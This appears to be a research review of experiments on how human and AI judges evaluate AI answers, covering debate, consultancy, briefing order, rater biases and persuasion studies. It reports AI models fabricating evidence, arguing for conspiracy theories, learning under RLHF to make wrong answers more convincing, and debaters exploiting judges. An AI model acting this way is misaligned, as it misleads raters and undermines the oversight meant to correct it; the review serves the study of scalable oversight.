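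Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then took part in three rounds of either debate or consultancy, in which GPT-4o argued from relevant sources and the judge could ask questions. After the last round, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each procedure.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
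|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points, not significant |

Debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and sceptics' by 7.0, comparing their judgments before and after, which is the better measure of a briefing. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that debate helps most when judges hold mainstream beliefs. The difference between the groups in the last column comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up right in only 29% of sessions and sceptics in 47%. People who distrust official advice about a virus may also be slower to trust a chatbot. Once the researchers allowed for repeated judgments by the same people, they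 couldn't rule out chance as the reason debate's lead differed between the groups (p = 0.13).

The judges' general beliefs also had little to do with their mistakes. Before any debate, sceptics judged 62% of claims correctly and mainstream judges 64%. Someone who firmly believes that masks work may well reject the true claim about cloth ones. So although the experiment recruited people with strong beliefs, it offers only limited evidence about errors that such beliefs cause.

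When consultants argued for the wrong answer against judges who had started out right, the judges' accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Accuracy rose from zero to 74.7% when correct consultants opposed mistaken judges. Across all sessions, including those where the consultant agreed with the judge, final accuracy was about 84% with a correct consultant and 37% with a wrong one.

Those two figures can be used to estimate how often a single adviser would have to be right to match debate. If the adviser were right in a share q of sessions, judges' final accuracy would be 84q + 37(1 − q), which reaches debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. An AI that argued for its own answer would therefore have made these judges more accurate than debate did if it was right more than about 70% of the time. This assumes that its mistakes would be no more persuasive than the wrong answers advisers were assigned to defend,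 which may be too optimistic.

No group received the sources alone, so the experiment can't show that debating itself helped. Two AI models that classified the arguments found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates and roughly half of consultancies, so debate judges may simply have read more evidence. In the Google DeepMind study, where some raters saw evidence alone, quotations raised accuracy but a simple form of debate didn't.

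Debate made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a correct verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. A developer who weighted labels by confidence would therefore do better to assign every consultancy verdict 50% confidence than to use the confidence those judges reported.

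### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, provides a stronger test of false beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, including fusion reactors, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They first asked each judge a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

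Here the judges' general beliefs did predict their mistakes. Before the debate, judges with the true general belief picked the right statement 61.7% of the time, and those with the false belief did so only 20.0% of the time. After the debate, these figures rose to 70.2% and 44.4%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the overall gain of 16 points was.

The debates probably gave judges some information, because even those who started above 50% improved. If the debates had only confused judges into guessing, those judges would have fallen towards 50%. The rise from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with the false belief doesn't by itself show that they learned the truth, since guessing would also have moved them towards 50%. After the debates, they still did slightly worse than chance.

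The 16-point gain may overstate what debate achieves. Two other groups in the experiment read the same kind of debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed the debate. By that verdict, one group's accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points.

Consultancy left judges' accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. If a developer had asked these judges whether the adviser helped, they might well have said yes.

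The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. The supposedly true statement about bioprinting is that 3D printers have "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a well-informed person might reasonably dispute. The researchers also required each debater to stick to its general position. In one debate, this forced an AI to deny that anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft while its opponent cited Concorde. A result of 59% is modest against opposition that weak.

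### Mistakes corrected and right answers lost

Both experiments recorded verdicts before and after each procedure, which shows how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it overturned. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two papers. The technology rows cover the 92 judges in the main debate group and the 80 in the consultancy group.

| Claims and procedure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
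|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Technology, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy did in either experiment, even though half of the consultants were defending the wrong answer. Its only advantage was that fewer judges abandoned a right answer. That is valuable for raters who are usually right, but less so for raters who share a misconception, because they start with few right answers.

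Judges with a false general belief weren't noticeably harder to correct than judges with a true one, at least about technology. Debate corrected 13 of the first group's 36 wrong answers and 6 of the second group's 18. The first group ended up less accurate mainly because it began with many more wrong answers. These numbers are small, and few people care much whether exascale computers exist. Judges might defend a belief about vaccines or politics more stubbornly, although the COVID-19 sceptics didn't.

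The gap between the groups remained when the researchers combined judges into voting panels of three. Panels with a majority of false believers went from 19.4% to 41.7% after the debates, while those with a majority of true believers went from 66.7% to 83.3%. Discussion among the judges after they read a debate produced no measurable improvement.

### AI judges

Developers would like an AI to judge debates, since people are slow and expensive, but the evidence that debate helps AI judges is weaker than the evidence that it helps human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the work of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy in their experiments, but it offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly unless the debaters could see a text hidden from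 the judge. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

The October 2026 experiment also produced mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and large models already knew most of the answers. They report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used debate to produce training rewards, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

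Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters were also given the judges' backgrounds, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without an assigned identity. This is surprising if false beliefs cause errors, because half of the assigned identities were sceptical. Assigning a belief to a model may change its answers without removing its knowledge.

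### Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can pick the right one without finding what is wrong with the other, and many correct verdicts are lucky guesses. If every judge either understands the decisive point or guesses, 84% accuracy would mean that 68% understood it, and 70% accuracy would mean that only 40% did.

Judges can also beat chance without understanding the question. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers think judges either caught the AI in a clumsy lie or got it to argue for the other side, and concluded that it was defending the wrong answer. When neither happened, they remained unsure. A judge who reasons this way has learned which side the researchers assigned to the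 AI, and the method will stop working once AIs lie more skilfully. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time.

Other clues had nothing to do with the story. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues hid each pair of speeches until both were ready. They also told judges to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, which rewards guessing what the author had in mind. Some judges in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues said they chose the more detailed answer. In the single-turn experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its side, even though correct arguments weren't significantly longer than incorrect ones.

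Michael et al. and Khan et al. both examined why judges went wrong, but only in cases where the verdict was wrong. Michael et al. attributed 38% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates partly to judges missing a clear argument from the honest side, and 29% partly to dishonest debaters playing to a false intuition. The same inattention and intuitions presumably affected some of the correct verdicts too, so we can't tell from these analyses how many judges reached the right answer by luck.

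Researchers could check whether a judge reached the right answer by luck by asking judges to mark the sentence that contains the decisive error, in cases where the researchers already know its location. A judge who chose the right answer but marked a harmless sentence would count as lucky. OpenAI's tests of code critics had errors with known locations, because contractors had inserted the bugs themselves. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification with every final verdict, which would allow a rougher version of this check.

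The October 2026 experiment also tested understanding by having some judges read a debate on one statement and then answer a question on a related one. For example, a question about a crash in 2000 followed a debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should have found the new question easier. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the statement the judges assessed before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the range of plausible values ran from 49% to 67%, so the difference could also have been chance.

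The reasons behind a verdict matter most when developers use verdicts for training. If judges reject wrong answers because the AI defending them lies badly, training will reward better lies. A smoother argument won't help much if judges reject those answers because an opponent quoted the passage that refutes them. Khan and colleagues found some support for this difference. Selecting more persuasive consultants made an AI judge less accurate, but selecting more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

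Selecting the best of several drafts puts only mild pressure on debaters, and training them has produced more mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a weaker AI judge on math problems. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

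## Experiments on raters who see the AI's answer before they check it

Raters usually know which answer the AI prefers, because that answer is what they are assessing, whereas judges in a typical debate experiment don't. Two tendencies could distort raters' judgment as soon as they read the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember whatever supports an existing belief. Together they could lead a rater to adopt a false belief from the AI's answer and then read a briefing as support for it.

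### An early success with an unreliable assistant

An early experiment suggested that people could overcome an AI's mistakes by questioning it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at a task than the people supervising it but worse than the experts who check the results. Here an answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with an Anthropic assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects, and the other answered questions from QuALITY, the set about long stories, with only five minutes per question.

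| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These figures come from four people per task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the AI did, which broke the assumption that the AI knew more. They acknowledged that excluding these people made it harder to see cases where the AI fails to help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which ordinary raters don't. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the AI to 80% with it, a bigger rise than in their accuracy.

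Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages to the AI before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. If people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options, they will score 43% + 57%/4, or about 57%, which is what they scored alone. If they copy the AI on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they will score 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 75.5%. They could match the observed 75.4% this way without evaluating the AI's reasoning. The strategy would not beat the AI alone if the AI already answered correctly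 every question that people could answer themselves.

The message counts are only weak support for this account, since people may talk longer about hard questions whatever their strategy. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY, where the gain was even larger and outside knowledge was little use. Participants there asked the AI for quotations and found them in the story. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check an AI, at least when they have the source.

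### Questions that few people could answer alone

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers selected questions so that the AI's initial answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

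Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then questioned GPT-3.5, typically spending about seven minutes per question, and gave a new probability. They couldn't search the web, but the researchers passed on tips from the earlier experiment, such as asking about specific facts and restarting the chat to see whether the AI would contradict itself.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by copying GPT-3.5's initial answers. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which that initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. These figures imply that people were right about 82% of the time when the initial answer was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

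Half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before the chat. Psychologists have found that considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias, and here reading both arguments made people move less towards the AI. Those who read them typically multiplied their odds on GPT-3.5's initial answer by about three between their first and last estimates, compared with five for the others. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

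Overall, the group that read both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group that read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities by the Brier score (p = 0.006). The researchers attribute this to how often GPT-3.5 was right, since people who confidently follow a usually correct adviser tend to score well.

### Twenty minutes of research

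The second study came closer to a rater's work because participants could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. The AI, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, answered 36 of the 48 correctly. Participants gave a probability before seeing its answer, another after reading the answer and its reasoning, and a third after about 20 minutes of web research. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

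Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Between their first and last estimates, people moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. The research questions were meant to widen that gap but narrowed it, because people who had them moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers and less far towards its right ones.

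In the study's first wave of 67 people, those with research questions did slightly worse, at 72% compared with 74% (p = 0.027). The researchers had told these participants to spend any leftover time verifying claims in GPT-4's answer, which may have encouraged them to look for support. For the 39 people in the second wave, the researchers dropped that instruction and offered a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. The difference in accuracy disappeared, but people still became more confident in wrong answers.

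Another ten people did the research without seeing anything from the AI, and they also averaged 73%. This group is far too small to show that GPT-4's answers didn't help. Its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 64% to 82%. GPT-4's answers could therefore have raised people's accuracy by about ten points or lowered it by eight. The researchers also recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

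### Why research might strengthen a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of GPT-4's answer as support for its conclusion. This could happen with one of their questions, which asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 first translated the opening words, then compared the verbs *klaku*, to weep, and *krixa*, to cry out. If someone looks up the opening words and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly, they learn that it can translate some Lojban, but not which sentence is better, because both begin with those words. If they count this as evidence for the conclusion anyway, they will grow more confident in it with each detail they confirm.

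The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before researching the question. Questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may also lead people to misleading web pages, in which case they might have reached the same wrong answers without seeing GPT-4's. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have one group research the questions before seeing the AI's answers and another group afterwards, then compare the groups on the questions the AI gets wrong.

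The research questions may not have helped because many of them were poor. For the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 28 of its 72 research questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. For Lojban the figure was 4 out of 18, and one question about the funeral sentence asked people to check the opening words, which are the same in both options. Following six questions may also have distracted people from investigating in their own way. Or the subjects may have been too hard to learn in 20 minutes, although few people in the second wave took longer when they could. The March 2026 version of *Confirmation bias* limits its null results to the simple methods and settings tested.

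### When the search results are the problem

Searching online can make people more likely to believe a falsehood, even one that no AI has suggested. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. The ground truth was the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers. In two experiments, one group was told to search online before giving a verdict and the other was not prompted to search. In the other three, people gave a verdict before searching and another afterward. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

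| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| Search before any verdict (study 1) | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Search before any verdict, with browser tracking (study 5) | +10.7 | +15 |
| Verdict, search, new verdict (study 2) | +7.1 | +2.1, not significant |
| The same articles months later (study 3) | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Articles about COVID-19 (study 4) | +6.7 | +3.0, not significant |

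The researchers' main explanation is a "data void", a topic on which most of the available pages come from unreliable sources. In study 5, a browser extension recorded people's search results. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. People often got unreliable results because they copied the article's wording. When they searched for the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that America faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

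A rater could make the same mistake with a chatbot's answer. If she searches for "knuckle cracking wears away cartilage", she may find pages that repeat the myth, whereas a search for "knuckle cracking research" might find the studies. This problem differs from the one Recchia and colleagues propose, because even an open-minded rater can go wrong if the pages she finds are bad. A briefing that supplied good sources would avoid it, and so might a warning not to search with the answer's words.

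The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only false articles with a more certain verdict, the main effect was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Searching can also help, as in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the web, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, so their searches may partly have confirmed what they already believed.

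### How well raters keep track of their own judgments

A common proposal is to have raters record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, so that they can compare the two. How well this works may depend on how firmly they hold that judgment. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with choice blindness, a method from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and checks whether the person notices.

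Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses, as raters do for RLHF, and explained some of their choices on a second page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, praised it for "specific and accurate information".

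The 91% figure may overstate how many judgments were empty, because Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person said that the response wasn't the one they had chosen, and some people may have kept quiet about what looked like a software fault. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations still described the original choice. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment also had no ground truth and no briefing, so it can't show whether people would abandon a judgment based on something they knew. It suggests that asking raters to explain a label is a weak check on whether they agree with it, because explanations of swapped choices were as long as explanations of real choices and took about as long to write.

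Unstable labels can also damage a reward model without anyone noticing. Wu trained two reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels for one model, and 33% for the other, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. But the usual test measures how often the model ranks the preferred answer higher, and moderate damage barely changed that figure. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 points.

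### Recording a judgment first

In both studies by Recchia and colleagues, people recorded a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and they still moved towards wrong answers. Recording a verdict first didn't stop people who judged news articles from being misled either. In study 2 by Aslett and colleagues, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to false. Giving a verdict first may even have reduced the benefit of searching more than the harm. Searching increased belief in true articles much less in study 2 than in study 1, where people hadn't given a verdict before searching, but it increased belief in false articles by about as much in both. The two studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

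Specialists seem to hold on to a recorded judgment more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's predictions from the start, and others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after seeing its predictions. Recording a diagnosis took no extra time overall. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who relied on it from the start did slightly better, despite following some of its mistakes.

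Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier work with non-specialists. When people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, one experiment found slightly better predictions, another found no difference, and a third found less reliance on wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimates before seeing an AI's. In their final estimates, they gave slightly more weight to their own first figure than to the AI's, but they still moved towards the AI's, and moved further under time pressure.

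Having raters record a judgment before they see the AI's answer can't replace a briefing that corrects their misconceptions, because it preserves confident misconceptions along with confident knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers to a set of puzzles differed from an AI's. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. A rater who is sure that cracking knuckles causes arthritis would probably record that belief and keep it.

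### Hiding the AI's answer for longer

Another option is to let raters do their research before they see the AI's answer. Some participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues chose to do this, asking the assistant for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI did worse when it presented its answer and reasoning before they had tried the problem. The participants' notes are only anecdotes, but they fit the Google DeepMind result that evidence without a verdict helped raters.

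Raters have to read the AI's answer to rate it, but a developer could first turn the disputed claim into a neutral question, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and have raters research it before they see either answer. This would be harder for a long answer with dozens of claims. Recchia and colleagues also warn that raters may guess what the AI would say. Someone assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows that it will claim to be honest, and may be inclined to believe it.

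Hiding a good AI answer until raters have made their own judgment can make their final judgment worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis of a difficult case either before or after making their own. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% without the AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors had little to gain from overriding it.

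The order may also affect the AI. Doctors in the second group pasted their own assessments into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to ignore these assessments at first, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that its supposedly independent analysis borrowed from them. A developer who records a rater's first judgment should therefore keep it from any AI that writes her briefing, because the briefing may otherwise repeat any mistake in it.

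### Briefing raters before they see the answer

Two experiments suggest that information has more influence when it comes first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated quantities after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that could pull their estimates towards it. The anchor affected estimates more when it came before the background. If the anchor were 100 and the truth 200, the reported averages would correspond to estimates of about 151 with the anchor first and 168 with the background first.

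In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and users' reviews before reporting their attitude and how likely they were to buy. The AI summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. If raters respond similarly, putting an expert's briefing before a chatbot's answer would help mainly by reducing the answer's influence. But if an AI wrote the briefing, putting it first could increase the briefing's influence, including when it was wrong.

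Neither experiment tested whether a true briefing produces more accurate labels when raters read it before the answers rather than after. Researchers could test this by giving some raters a paragraph about knuckles before the two answers and giving others the same paragraph afterward. Some raters would need to get a false paragraph instead, since an order that makes true briefings more effective might also make false ones more effective.

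## Experiments with false, selective or persuasive briefings

Researchers have also tested information meant to mislead, usually by instructing an AI to argue for a false claim. Most participants reported beliefs or opinions rather than labelling AI outputs. But like raters briefed on an unfamiliar subject, they had to decide whether to believe claims they couldn't easily check.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

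Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to judge 20 news headlines each. People rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. One group saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the example of a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

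A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. In the Google DeepMind study, a wrong verdict alone did no significant harm, perhaps because those raters could search the web and had been warned that the information might mislead them.

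People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. But if people were mostly right to begin with, part of the difference may be because honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can move up by only one point but down by three.

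Reasoning skill did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. The researchers measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that people can spot with a little thought. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, which suggests that developers shouldn't choose raters by asking how much they know.

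Faulty logic in a misleading explanation sometimes helped people resist it. When the premises didn't support the verdict, people rated false headlines 0.35 points lower than when the premises did. Faulty logic didn't detectably help with true headlines. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but this would do little for a rater who lacks facts. Suppose an explanation says that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis because it wears away cartilage, and losing cartilage causes arthritis. That argument is logically valid, so to reject it the rater has to know that cracking knuckles doesn't wear away cartilage.

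### Persuasion by volume of facts

In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which were told to change the person's mind and randomly assigned one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than that simple instruction did. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

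The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for inaccurate claims.

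Falsehoods don't seem to have been more persuasive than truths. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so these results may overstate what a written briefing can do. Political opinions also lack a ground truth, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily an error. Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to testing false beliefs.

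### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with an AI could greatly reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. A participant named a theory and gave reasons for believing it, and the AI answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. Earlier corrections typically had modest effects.

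In two experiments with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) investigated why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, even though the AI still told people that the theory was false.

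This shows that evidence matters, but not whether the evidence has to be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

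| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Except in the third row, the AIs were allowed to lie, and arguing for a conspiracy theory raised people's belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered their belief. A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

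These results suggest that claims persuade people largely because they look factual. Truth had an advantage only when a rule limited the AI to accurate information, since fewer accurate facts support a false theory. Under that rule, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the facts it presented led it to the opposite conclusion. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

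The truth still made some difference. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People also became much less willing to post in support of a theory after hearing the case against it, but not significantly more willing after hearing the case for it. The researchers suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. A rater's label usually carries no such risk, so the changes in private belief probably better predict how raters would behave.

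People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In pooled data from all four experiments, limited to conversations where the AI followed its instructions, people rated the AI slightly higher when it argued against the theory. Both differences were too small for a developer to identify a misleading briefing by asking raters how useful they found it.

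### Can ordinary training teach an AI to mislead?

In the experiments above, researchers told the AIs to mislead or persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could learn to mislead without being told to. They used RLHF to train a small model to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and defend its answers. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, with the story in front of them.

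Training barely changed the model's accuracy but made its mistakes more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. The trained model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. A second experiment rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check code. Students who had ten minutes to check a program accepted wrong ones about 18 percentage points more often after this training.

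Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text, and it gave the reward model none of the story. As a result, the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not judge whether its answers were correct.

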